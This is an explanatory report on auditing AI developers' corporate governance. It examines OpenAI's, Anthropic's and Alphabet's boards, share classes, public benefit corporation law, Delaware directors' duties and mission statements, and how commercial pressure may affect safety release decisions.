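# Auditing the governance of AI companies: missions, boards, and the pull of profit on safety decisions

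## What a governance audit of an AI developer examines

A governance audit of an AI developer examines, against stated criteria, who controls the company and how its people make and check decisions about risk. Developers here are companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Alphabet (the parent of Google and of its AI unit, Google DeepMind). Each of these three says it works for the benefit of humanity, but each also sells its models in a crowded market and spends enormous sums on training the next ones, so holding back a model that might be dangerous costs it money. The auditor asks whether anyone at the company has the power to hold the model back anyway, and how likely that person would be to use that power.

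### Who does what in a company

The shareholders who own a company elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the budget and decides the largest questions, such as whether to sell the business. Executives do the rest, which at an AI developer includes training models and bringing them to market. Boards delegate detailed work to small committees of directors, commonly one each for accounts, pay and nominations. Safety committees are less common. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, proposed that the law require every AI start-up to have a board-level safety committee.

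In a start-up, the owners have more direct control. Fan and Nguyen describe how venture capital firms buy preferred shares, which carry privileges such as payment ahead of other shareholders, and insist on board seats to protect their money. The people supervising the executives are therefore often waiting for a return on their investment. If the company later struggles to raise funds, new investors may demand a new board as a condition of investing. Commercial pressure can affect safety decisions through these ordinary arrangements, even if nobody behaves badly.

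The certificate of incorporation is the company's founding legal document. It binds the directors and sets the company's purpose and its share classes, which are categories of shares with their own voting and economic rights. Lawyers use these classes to separate votes from money. OpenAI's nonprofit parent owned 26% of the company's equity after the 2025 restructuring, but its control rests on a separate holding, the Class N shares. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026), a critic of that restructuring, pointed out that the nonprofit could sell the entire 26% and still control the board. At Anthropic, Class N is the nonvoting class, and business partners hold most of it, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. An auditor has to read the certificate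 because share classes with the same name can carry different rights at different companies.

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the company and its shareholders or, in a nonprofit, for its mission. A nonprofit parent is an organisation without shareholders that controls a business, so that the people in charge answer to a purpose. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose certificate of incorporation names a public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit with the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, but they need not put the benefit first.

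### Criterion, evidence, finding, opinion

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines an audit as a systematic and independent process of obtaining and evaluating evidence about an entity's actions or properties, and communicating the result to those with a stake in it. In practice, the auditor starts with a criterion (the standard to meet), gathers evidence, compares the two to reach a finding, and then gives an opinion, an overall judgement that others can rely on.

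A promise that OpenAI made in October 2025 provides an example of an audit criterion and the evidence to compare with it. The criterion is in paragraph 14 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. To win California's consent to its restructuring, OpenAI agreed that within a year at least one "current" director of the nonprofit, besides the chair of its safety committee, would serve on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. The evidence is a September 2026 announcement by the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit under its new name, that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was joining its board and would attend the company's board as a non-voting observer.

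Whether OpenAI kept the promise depends on what "current" meant, and an auditor would have to settle that first. If a newcomer like Christiano counts, OpenAI kept it with some weeks to spare. If "current" meant a person already on the board in October 2025, one of the sitting directors had to give up a seat at the company. *Our structure*, OpenAI's own account of the deal, seems to support this stricter reading, since it speaks of a second director who would "transition" to the nonprofit's board. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by critics of the company, used the lenient reading and counted the promise as kept. It still judged that OpenAI had met the minimum and missed the intent, because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sat on both boards. A reader can accept that finding and reject the opinion, so an audit should keep the two separate.

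### The company, the model and the application

Auditors of computer systems had long examined organisations as well as machines. Mökander and colleagues applied this practice to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in a three-layer scheme. A governance audit examines the developer's procedures, lines of accountability and quality management. A model audit tests the model after its initial training and before release, for qualities such as performance, truthfulness and resistance to attack. An application audit examines a product built on the model, such as a recruitment tool, and continues while customers use it. The layers depend on one another. For example, monitoring a product after launch requires the developer to have a plan for doing so, which only a governance audit can verify.

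For the governance layer, they set at least three tasks. The auditor reviews whether the company's structures and quality management can catch the risks specific to these models, creates a dated record of how each model was developed and the reasons for its developers' choices, and maps who is responsible for what. These tasks require the deepest level of access, covering premises, documents and staff. The main readers of the report are the company's own managers and directors, who usually keep it private and may ignore its recommendations. This arrangement suits a board that wants to find its own faults, but does little when the board itself is the problem.

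Those tasks also stay close to the development process. They don't cover how directors are elected or what investors can do to a board that disappoints them, though at a company short of money these may determine whether the procedures hold. More recent work starts from the company as a whole. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for outside experts with deep access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. They treat governance as one of three lenses, alongside models and systems and computing hardware. They want to avoid what they call the abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company. For example, the flagship product may be well guarded while an internal model with wider permissions is not. Governance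 also affects how far an auditor can trust other evidence, since a reassuring test report is less reliable if its writer was under pressure to meet a launch date.

### The questions an auditor asks

1. What does the mission say, and who can enforce it? The leading developers' missions are nearly interchangeable, as Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, shows in a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She argues that, whatever their legal form, these companies end up resolving conflicts in favour of financial interest. If she is right, wording is a poor guide to conduct, and more depends on who may go to a court or a regulator when directors neglect the mission.

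2. Who elects the directors, and who can remove them? The two powers can lie in different hands. In the California Attorney General's memorandum, OpenAI's nonprofit has "sole" power to appoint the company's directors, but that word is missing from its power to remove them. The campaigners who wrote Not For Private Gain's *November update* accordingly describe the right to dismiss as non-exclusive. If they are right, someone else may be able to remove a director whom the nonprofit wants to keep.

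3. What do the directors know, and what do they own? In July 2026 OpenAI named the heads of two banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to its boards, with a stock market listing possible in 2027, as Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reported. Running a bank is good preparation for a listing. Questioning a technical report on whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack takes other knowledge, of the kind Christiano brought two months later. As for ownership, a director with shares in the developer, or in one of its suppliers or customers, has a private reason to favour a launch.

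4. Who can halt a release? The auditor looks for a named person or body, for whatever sets the power in motion, and for anyone who can overrule it. At OpenAI the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee may stop a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. At Anthropic the answer is harder to find. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, put the question to Kevin Frazier, who directs a law and AI programme at the University of Texas. Frazier did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board.

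5. What information reaches the people who hold that power? The chair of OpenAI's safety committee may attend all meetings of the company's board and receives whatever that board regularly receives, plus anything further it gets on safety and security. This is generous, but it still leaves the chair dependent on what executives choose to tell the board. When OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, their public complaint was that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

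6. Who checks? Candidates include internal audit (a unit inside the company that is independent of management and reports to the board), outside auditors and public authorities. Mökander and colleagues note the trade-off: insiders see more but may collude with the people they examine, while outsiders are freer but often cannot get at internal processes.

The developers differ most visibly in who elects the board. The table compares three of them as of December 2026. Its last column concerns a mission guardian, which is a person or body that investors don't choose and that has the power to put the mission ahead of investors' interests. Lévesque classes Alphabet as a traditional for-profit corporation, so its row follows the general rule for such companies.

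| Developer | Legal form | Who elects the board | Mission guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation's board | Yes: the Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | PBC, on the stock market since November 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake, elects four of seven directors; shareholders elect the other three, and the founders hold 50.1% of those votes | Yes: the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
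| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Ordinary for-profit corporation | Shareholders | None |

A "yes" in the last column means that a legal power exists, but it doesn't show how independent the holder of that power is. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many of the Foundation's directors also on the company's board, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees.

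### Design and operation

An auditor judges both the design of each safeguard, meaning whether it would work if people followed it, and its operation, meaning whether people follow it and it works in practice. Suppose a developer has a rule that no model goes to customers until a safety committee has signed a risk report. To judge the design, the auditor checks whether the committee gets the report early enough to read it and whether the chief executive can waive the rule. To judge the operation, the auditor compares the signature and launch dates for the last ten releases. If three signatures came after the launch, the rule failed in operation for those releases.

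Judging how a company's governance operates costs far more than judging its design. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest, the auditor spends a few weeks or months on one system, largely accepts the company's statements, and cannot detect gaps between documents and practice. At the next, the auditor spends months examining decision records and logs of concerns that staff escalated, and interviewing people across departments. This auditor can confirm that the company followed its release rule in a particular case. Their rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for the lower level and $1 million or more for the higher. In January 2026 they described the lower level as the peak of current practice, so outsiders had far more evidence about the design of governance than about its operation.

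Emergency powers are especially hard to test. A committee that has never halted a release may have had no reason to, or it may be unwilling, and the record looks the same either way. An auditor can sometimes see a power weaken without a crisis. Anthropic's trust has the right to elect four of the seven directors, but *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of those four seats was vacant on 7 October 2026, before the listing. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie, so the trust's directors lacked the majority that the certificate allowed them.

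OpenAI's board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman and used it. By Fan and Nguyen's account, nearly 670 of some 700 employees then threatened to leave. Within five days he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. The episode is therefore good evidence on whether the board could uphold an unpopular decision, but weaker evidence on what it would have done about a dangerous model.

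### Kinds of evidence

Statutes and court rulings establish what directors may and must do, but seldom how they will act. Founding documents show who holds which power, but outsiders can't always read them; the agreement behind Anthropic's trust, for example, is not public. Written procedures describe how a company should make release decisions, but finding out how it made them takes minutes, decision logs and interviews, which few outsiders see. Aprill complained to Stokel-Walker that companies have to disclose too little for anyone to know how well they are governed. Auditors therefore have to rely heavily on past conflicts that became public, outside assessments, and the history of other companies that tried to tie themselves to a mission. Public conflicts are a skewed sample, because the public doesn't hear about a board that quietly delays a risky model. Outside assessments are limited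 by how much access the assessors had. The other companies have longer records, some covering decades, but they faced different risks and needed far less capital.

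## What company law asks of directors when safety costs money

Courts leave directors wide freedom in everyday decisions, but since 1919 they have also given some support to the idea that directors must maximise profit. Critics of the AI industry often argue from this idea that a developer without a special legal form cannot put safety first. The relevant law is mostly Delaware's, because most large American companies incorporate there, including Anthropic and OpenAI's business. Delaware's Court of Chancery, whose judges decide business disputes without a jury, hears lawsuits against directors, and the Delaware Supreme Court hears appeals.

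### Must directors maximise profit?

The classic authority for the claim that directors must put shareholders' profit first is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*, a Michigan Supreme Court case. In 1916 the Ford Motor Company had nearly $54 million in cash and bonds and could expect a profit of more than $60 million in the coming year. Henry Ford, who dominated the company, decided to pay no special dividends for the time being. He planned to roughly double the plant, build a smelter and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, which meant giving up at least $48 million. He said he wanted to employ more people and spread the benefits of the business. Minority shareholders sued. Ostrander (1919) wrote for the court that companies of this kind exist "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors could choose how to pursue that purpose but not replace it with another. The court made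 the company pay a dividend of about $19.3 million.

The court in *Dodge v. Ford* did not stop the expansion, however. Ostrander wrote that judges "are not business experts" and that companies often have to plan for a long future. The company kept its building programme of about $24 million, and the board still decided car prices. Rhee (2023) calls the famous sentence about profit a gratuitous remark. Roe (2021) doubts that the plan was as charitable as it sounded. Henry Ford needed cash for his huge new River Rouge factory and paid high wages to keep unions out. Admitting in court that he was protecting a monopoly would have hurt the brand. The Michigan judgment also does not bind Delaware courts.

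eBay v. Newmark (2010), a Delaware case, is stronger authority. eBay owned 28.4% of craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, and Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster owned the rest. They ran most of the advertisements for free and did not want to earn more from the site. After eBay began to compete with craigslist, they adopted a "poison pill", which dilutes the holding of any outsider who acquires a large block of shares. They said it would protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths. The judge admired their wish to serve communities but cancelled the pill. The judge ruled that they had to promote the company's value for its shareholders because they had chosen a for-profit company and accepted millions of dollars from eBay.

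On the day they adopted the poison pill, Newmark and Buckmaster also staggered the board elections, so that eBay could no longer elect a director on its own. The judge reviewed this change under a more lenient test than the pill and let it stand, although the same directors had made it during the same quarrel.

Delaware judges distinguish between what directors ought to do and how strictly a court will review what they did. Cook (2026), writing for the Court of Chancery in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, restated both standards. Directors of an ordinary company ought to maximise its long-term value for shareholders, and may serve employees, customers or the public only as a means to that end. When a shareholder challenges an ordinary decision, the court applies the business judgment rule and won't second-guess directors who informed themselves, had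 no personal interest in the outcome and acted in good faith. Carelessness matters only if it amounts to gross negligence, which in company law means something close to recklessness. For sales of control and takeover defences such as craigslist's pill, the court uses a stricter test, called enhanced scrutiny, and asks whether the directors acted reasonably. It applies its strictest test, entire fairness, in cases such as a deal where a controlling owner is on both sides.

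Release decisions normally fall under the business judgment rule. The judge in eBay v. Newmark explained that, under this rule, courts do not question directors' rational judgments that generosity to others, such as charitable gifts or higher wages, will eventually benefit shareholders. An AI developer can justify holding back an unsafe model more easily than a company can justify gifts or higher wages, because a model that helped someone commit a serious crime could bring lawsuits, scare off corporate customers and invite regulation. Newmark and Buckmaster, the craigslist directors in the eBay case, made no serious attempt to connect their policy to profit.

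McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, put more weight on the duty to maximise shareholder wealth. In their view, this norm dictates that profit should win when it conflicts with safety, although the business judgment rule gives managers "significant leeway". The two views lead to different results only when nearly all of the expected harm would fall on people outside the company. Directors then have no honest business reason for caution, so they must either invent one or put profit first. For most other decisions, the law does make profit the purpose of a company, but shareholders mostly cannot force directors to maximise it.

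### The duty to monitor critical risks

One part of Delaware law can push directors towards safety. Under the Caremark decision of 1996, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious compliance problems to them, and must not ignore what they learn from it.

Courts rarely enforced this duty before *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. In 2015 listeria in the company's products killed three people, and the recall brought it to the verge of bankruptcy, according to the law firm Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019). A shareholder sued the directors and lost in the Court of Chancery, but the Supreme Court revived the case in an opinion by Chief Justice Strine (2019). The shareholder alleged that Blue Bell had no board committee on food safety, as Willkie (2019) noted. Managers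 reported to the board on general operations and decided whether to mention food safety. According to JD Supra, the court held that Caremark "would be a chimera" if directors could satisfy it with such a system where compliance is "mission critical". Blue Bell was a private company, as Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* points out, so privately held AI developers cannot assume that they are exempt.

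In 2021 the Court of Chancery let shareholders bring a similar claim against Boeing's directors, who had given no committee specific responsibility for aircraft safety before two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people.

The risk of a dangerous model seems as central to an AI developer as the risk of listeria is to an ice cream maker. If a court agreed, directors who received no regular safety reports could be personally liable. Delaware allows a company's certificate of incorporation to free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, and a Caremark oversight failure counts as disloyalty. An auditor can therefore check whether a board committee is responsible for safety, whether it receives reports on a fixed schedule, and whether managers can leave bad news out of them.

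The duty is still modest. Delaware courts have described Caremark as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). The Blue Bell and Boeing rulings allowed the cases to go ahead but did not find the directors liable. Both industries also had detailed safety rules that a company could break, and a plaintiff has less to point to where the law barely covers a risk from AI. Caremark requires directors to monitor the risk, so a board that reads an alarming report, discusses it properly and releases the model anyway has probably met the duty.

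### When the company is for sale

Directors' duty to put shareholders' financial interests first is strictest when they sell control of the company. Once they have decided to sell, they must seek the best price reasonably available to shareholders. They may not prefer a lower bid because the bidder would treat employees, customers or the public better. The rule takes its name from Revlon, a cosmetics company whose takeover reached the Delaware Supreme Court in 1986.

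The 2022 sale of Twitter to Elon Musk illustrates the problem. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis said that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police the public square, they would have breached their duties by refusing his offer, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company.

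The duty to get the best price begins when a board decides to sell, and a board may resist a bid that it thinks is too low. Directors who think a bid is generous can't resist it on that ground, and under Revlon they can't resist it because they distrust the buyer. If the company were an AI developer, its models, its safety staff and the decision about the next release would all pass to the highest bidder. The directors of an ordinary developer, however careful they have been, can't require a buyer to be cautious if that would cost shareholders money.

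A 2025 change to Delaware's corporation law may have made even this duty harder to enforce. Under the amended section 144, a court generally leaves a deal alone if disinterested directors approved it in good faith and without gross negligence. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, conclude that this protection may now cover sales of control at ordinary companies too. Directors would still have to seek the best price, but shareholders would find it harder to win a case against directors who didn't.

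### The public benefit corporation

Directors of an ordinary company have to justify caution by its value to shareholders, but directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) don't. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit. The section doesn't specify how much weight each should get, so a board can meet this duty whether it gives the public a great deal of weight or very little.

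The same section protects almost any balance the directors strike. They satisfy their duties if their decision is informed, disinterested, and not "such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Cook compared the last condition to the test for waste, which is met only if the company received practically nothing for what it gave.

Owning shares in the company does not by itself make a director "interested", so a director with a large shareholding can still qualify for the protection. If a director has no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty when a court decides whether the certificate shields the director from damages, unless the certificate says otherwise. Without such a provision, a director who never asks for a safety report runs a greater financial risk, under Caremark, than one who reads the report and gives the public's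 interest no weight.

The July 2026 ruling in Drakes Landing illustrates how the protection works. MPower, a PBC that lends to international students, ran short of cash in early 2025. Two of its lenders offered $20 million on terms that would raise their holding from about 25% of the shares to nearly 85%. The conversion price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the 2021 funding round. Investors holding more than half the shares objected and asked for a vote. Some shareholders sued after a committee of three disinterested directors hired its own advisers, looked for better offers and approved the deal without a vote.

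Cook dismissed the case. He held, for the first time in Delaware, that the directors of a PBC have no duty under Revlon to get the best price, because that duty conflicts with their duty to balance. He left open whether a court might still examine whether their balancing was reasonable. The plaintiffs had complained only that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal, which concerned just one of the three interests directors must balance. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) summarized the ruling as saying that PBC directors "can and must" balance. It is uncertain what "must" requires, since the court never examined whether this committee had balanced the interests.

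Section 366 requires a PBC to give its shareholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must include the objectives that the board has set for the public benefit, the standards the board uses to measure progress, the facts measured against those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. Because the board chooses both the objectives and the standards, it decides how its own performance is measured. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider certify it, although its certificate or bylaws may require both. Whether a developer has added those requirements is informative and easy to check.

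Section 367 limits who can sue over the balance. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million when that is less than 2%. In a private PBC worth $500 billion, the plaintiffs would need shares worth $10 billion. If the same company were listed, they would need only $2 million, or 0.0004% of the shares. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, it therefore became possible for many small investment funds to hold enough shares to sue.

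Members of the public have no such right, even though the benefit is meant for them. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct. Lawmakers probably chose this rule because few people would agree to be directors if anyone with such an interest could sue them for striking the wrong balance. When a company's stated benefit is the good of humanity, everyone alive has an interest in it. Someone injured by a model may still sue under ordinary injury law, but usually only after the harm, and cannot use the PBC statute to demand that the board reconsider.

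Enforcing the stated purpose of a public benefit corporation (PBC) is left to its investors, who have little reason to complain about a release that was reckless but profitable. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports very little public litigation over these purposes. The form has spread, and *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, by the law firm Weil, counts nearly two dozen PBCs that are publicly traded or preparing to be. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think a PBC can use public benefit as a pretext for pursuing profit, and that little in the statute would prevent or hinder it. A state attorney general can sue a nonprofit's directors for neglecting its mission, so OpenAI's nonprofit parent has a public enforcer that a PBC alone does not.

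### Can a charter forbid directors to weigh profit?

A company could try to go further than balancing by stating in its certificate that directors must consider only the mission in certain decisions, as OpenAI's certificate does for safety and security. It is uncertain whether Delaware courts would uphold such a clause, because they have barely interpreted the PBC statute and Cook had no reason to address the point.

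The wording of the statute gives some grounds for doubt. Directors "shall" balance three interests, including the shareholders' financial interests. Lawmakers let a company's certificate of incorporation depart from some other defaults, for example by making a failure to balance count as disloyalty, but they gave no such permission for the balancing requirement itself. Section 365 also refers to "a decision" that involves the balance, which suggests that directors must balance the interests each time, not just on average.

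A defender of the clause could answer that the duty concerns how directors manage the company as a whole. A developer that ignores profit in a few safety decisions each year still pursues it in thousands of others. Investors can also read the certificate before they buy shares. *Amoral Drift* treats charter provisions committing a company to "clean" conduct as a protection that Delaware law allows. Newmark and Buckmaster's defeat doesn't settle the question, because they relied on a vague culture rather than a written clause.

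A clause limited to safety therefore seems more likely to be upheld than one that barred directors from considering profit in any decision. Even a valid clause needs someone willing to enforce it, and investors seldom sue directors for giving profit too much weight. The clause is more useful at a company where someone other than an investor, such as a nonprofit parent or a public official, can enforce it.

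### A delayed release under four sets of rules

Suppose a developer is ready to launch a model that should earn $300 million a month in profit. Its testers estimate a 2% chance that the model would help someone carry out a major cyberattack, and they think three months of work would remove the danger. An attack would cost the company $20 billion in damages and lost business, and everyone else $100 billion. These figures are invented.

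| | Delay by three months | Launch now |
|---|---|---|
| Profit lost | $900 million | None |
| Expected loss to the company from an attack | None | $400 million |
| Expected loss to everyone else | None | $2 billion |

The delay leaves shareholders $500 million worse off on average, but it is worth $1.5 billion if outsiders' losses count. The board decides to delay, and a shareholder sues.

In an ordinary company, the court would ask whether the directors were informed, disinterested and acting in good faith, but it would not redo their arithmetic. If the chance of an attack were 4.5% instead of 2%, the delay would pay for itself, and no judge would claim to know which estimate was right. The directors would be in legal trouble only if they recorded that shareholders would lose $500 million and that they didn't care, which is roughly the position that Newmark and Buckmaster defended. Even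 then, the court would probably rule too late to stop the delay, which would last only three months, whereas the court in Drakes Landing took nearly a year to dismiss the complaint.

Now suppose the board has decided to sell this ordinary company. One bidder offers $50 billion and promises to finish the safety work, while another offers $50.5 billion and intends to launch at once. The court would ask whether the directors had taken a reasonable route to the best price. If both offers were equally certain to go through, the directors would have to take the higher one, and they could not weigh the $2 billion of expected harm to outsiders against the extra $500 million. This is the position Gadinis described at Twitter.

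The directors of a PBC could record the $2 billion in the minutes and rely on it. They could also choose the lower bid. A court would ask whether they had informed themselves about all three interests, whether they were disinterested, and whether any sensible person could have approved the decision. But the board would meet that test just as easily if it had looked at the same table and launched the model immediately. The PBC form therefore makes a cautious decision easier to defend, but it doesn't give incautious directors a reason to act differently.

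Under a mission-only clause, assuming it is valid, the directors would have to leave out both the $900 million and the company's own expected loss of $400 million. They would compare the $2 billion of expected harm with whatever good the model could do for the public in those three months. A court would first have to decide whether the launch counted as a safety decision under the clause, and then whether the directors had really kept money out of it. Directors might still bring profit in indirectly, by arguing that early revenue pays for safety research or that customers would otherwise go to a less careful rival. Both arguments may be true, but a director who cared only about revenue would make them too.

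### Pressures that need no legal duty

The board could lawfully delay the launch in three of these four situations, and in the fourth it could have done so until it decided to sell. If directors still launch early, the reason is more likely to be something other than company law.

In an ordinary company, shareholders can replace the board without proving that the directors broke any duty. They can vote the directors out, or sell their shares to a bidder who will. Directors who want to keep their seats therefore have a reason to avoid decisions that depress the share price.

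AI companies also need capital. OpenAI took on investors because donations could not pay for its research. McDonnell and Rozenshtein expect conventional companies to raise more money than mission-led ones because they can promise higher returns. An expensive delay costs more shortly before a funding round than after it.

Employees of start-ups take much of their pay in shares, which they can sell only occasionally. In February 2024 OpenAI's staff were able to sell some to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, according to *Amoral Drift*. An employee waiting for such a sale loses money if a safety decision scares off the buyer. Talented researchers can also leave for a competitor within days, so a board has to give their views more weight than those of staff who are easy to replace.

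A few suppliers have comparable power because training a large model takes computing capacity that only a handful of firms can provide. Some of these firms also own part of the developer they supply. Microsoft both invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing capacity. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

Competition from rivals influences all of these groups. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that competition from Chinese models with fewer restrictions might lead Anthropic and OpenAI to rethink their guardrails. This pressure affects even conscientious directors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that one company's caution does little to reduce the gravest risks if its competitors don't slow down, so a director may sincerely conclude that holding back would sacrifice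 revenue for nothing.

### The amoral drift argument

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way such pressures wear down a company's social commitments. In their model, a bidder offers a high price for the shares of a listed company with many small shareholders, planning to raise profits by dropping a costly commitment such as clean production. Many shareholders would prefer the company to stay clean, but each knows that one small holding won't decide the outcome, feels little responsibility for it, and sells. The directors can foresee this, so they drop the commitment themselves before a bidder appears. Drift can occur even when no bid is expected, because directors believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value.

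*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adapts the argument to OpenAI and Anthropic, which both designed their structures to keep shareholders from overruling the board. The chapter argues that they guarded against the wrong people. As private companies, they had few traditional shareholders, but they had given large stakes to employees and technology suppliers, whom it calls "superstakeholders". Ordinary employees and suppliers want a company to be stable, since they lose their wages or their customer if it fails. Those who also have a stake in future profits gain enough from success to favour bigger risks. Unlike small shareholders, they can also cripple the company by leaving.

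The chapter's main evidence is the reversal of Altman's dismissal in November 2023. This is a good test in one respect, because a legal obligation to investors can't explain why the nonprofit's directors gave way. They had no shareholders and no duty to make a profit. Microsoft had offered jobs to the employees who threatened to leave, and the board could not hold out against Microsoft and the employees together.

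The episode is weaker evidence about employees' motives. Employees who feared for the value of their shares would have signed the threat to resign, but so would employees who trusted Altman or were angry that nobody had explained his dismissal. The chapter's discussion of motives is explicitly speculative.

A more basic objection is that scarce employees can also use their power in favour of safety. As the chapter notes, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and committed it to safety from the start. Researchers who could walk out over a chief executive's dismissal could also do so over a reckless launch. The argument holds only if owning shares reliably changes what such people want. That is plausible, and an auditor can examine it by asking how much of the staff's pay is in shares, when they can next sell, and whether those who raise concerns risk losing their shares.

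The chapter's view that traditional shareholders posed a "virtually nonexistent" threat is also out of date, because Anthropic now has public shareholders and OpenAI may follow. Hart and Zingales's original mechanism still fits neither company well, because a hostile bidder could not take control of Anthropic from its founders and trustees, or of OpenAI from its nonprofit, just by buying shares on the market. A falling share price would instead put pressure on the board through employees whose savings shrink and investors who hesitate over the next funding round.

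The argument is convincing as an account of who has leverage over a board, but less convincing as a prediction that the mission must lose. Testing that prediction would require decisions in which safety clearly cost money and employees and suppliers had time to react.

The chapter discusses remedies that follow from its diagnosis. A developer could make part of its employees' shares depend on safety results, or raise money through bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals. It could also issue debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute the holdings of everyone who had pushed for the change. The chapter also covers the difficulties with these remedies. Safety is hard to measure, and whoever measures it would control people's pay. Some dangers may appear only years after the shares have paid out. The forgivable bonds need buyers willing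 to lose money for a good cause, and there may be too few of them to finance an AI developer.

### How directors use their freedom

The law allows a careful board and a careless one to reach opposite decisions, so nobody can predict from the statute what a given board will decide. Directors' beliefs about their duties may matter more than the duties themselves. A board that thinks it must maximise profit will try to do so, and no court will correct the mistake unless somebody sues.

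The reported cases are also a poor sample of how boards behave, because most begin with an investor who has lost money. If a board launches a risky model and nothing goes wrong, nobody has a reason to sue, so an auditor cannot infer from the shortage of lawsuits how often this happens.

The shareholders in Drakes Landing could have asked to inspect MPower's books and records before they sued, but they didn't. As a result, the court never learned whether the committee had considered the students the company exists to serve. To avoid such doubts, Greco and Guarnera have since recommended that directors of a PBC record in the minutes that they considered each of the three interests. But minutes written with a lawsuit in mind will mention the public whether or not the directors considered it. An auditor would learn more by comparing the proposal executives first sent to the board with the board's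 final decision.

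## What mission statements commit a developer to

Company law leaves directors so much freedom that a developer's own promises may be the clearest standard an auditor has for judging a safety decision. The best known of these promises are the companies' missions. OpenAI's is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Anthropic's stated public benefit is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. An auditor can put five questions to statements like these:

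1. Which document is it in? A company can rewrite a web page or a policy in an afternoon. A nonprofit signs its tax return under penalty of perjury, and the tax authority can use the mission line to judge whether the organisation still deserves its exemption, as Willison (2026), a software developer, points out in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. A certificate of incorporation binds the directors.
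2. Who can change it? The auditor looks for someone outside management who has to consent, and for a duty to give notice.
3. Who can enforce it? A promise to humanity needs a particular person or office that can go to court over it.
4. Could anyone show that the company had breached it? The auditor tries to describe a decision that would plainly break the promise. If that is impossible, the statement is no use as an audit criterion.
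5. Does the company report progress, and who chooses the measures?

### OpenAI's mission

OpenAI's mission is strong in legal form. The business has the same mission as its nonprofit parent, and its certificate requires directors to consider only that mission in safety and security decisions. According to *Not For Private Gain* (2026), the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to make a change, and the nonprofit must give the attorneys general of California and Delaware 21 days' notice before it consents. The attorneys general have no veto, but they reserved the right to go to court if a dispute arises, according to *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. The nonprofit's approval is a weaker check than it looks, because most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board.

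OpenAI also has to report on its progress. Senior people from the company meet with the attorneys general's offices every quarter, and the nonprofit's directors meet with them twice a year, but nothing about the content of these meetings is public. The company must also publish an annual report, and had not done so by early September 2026.

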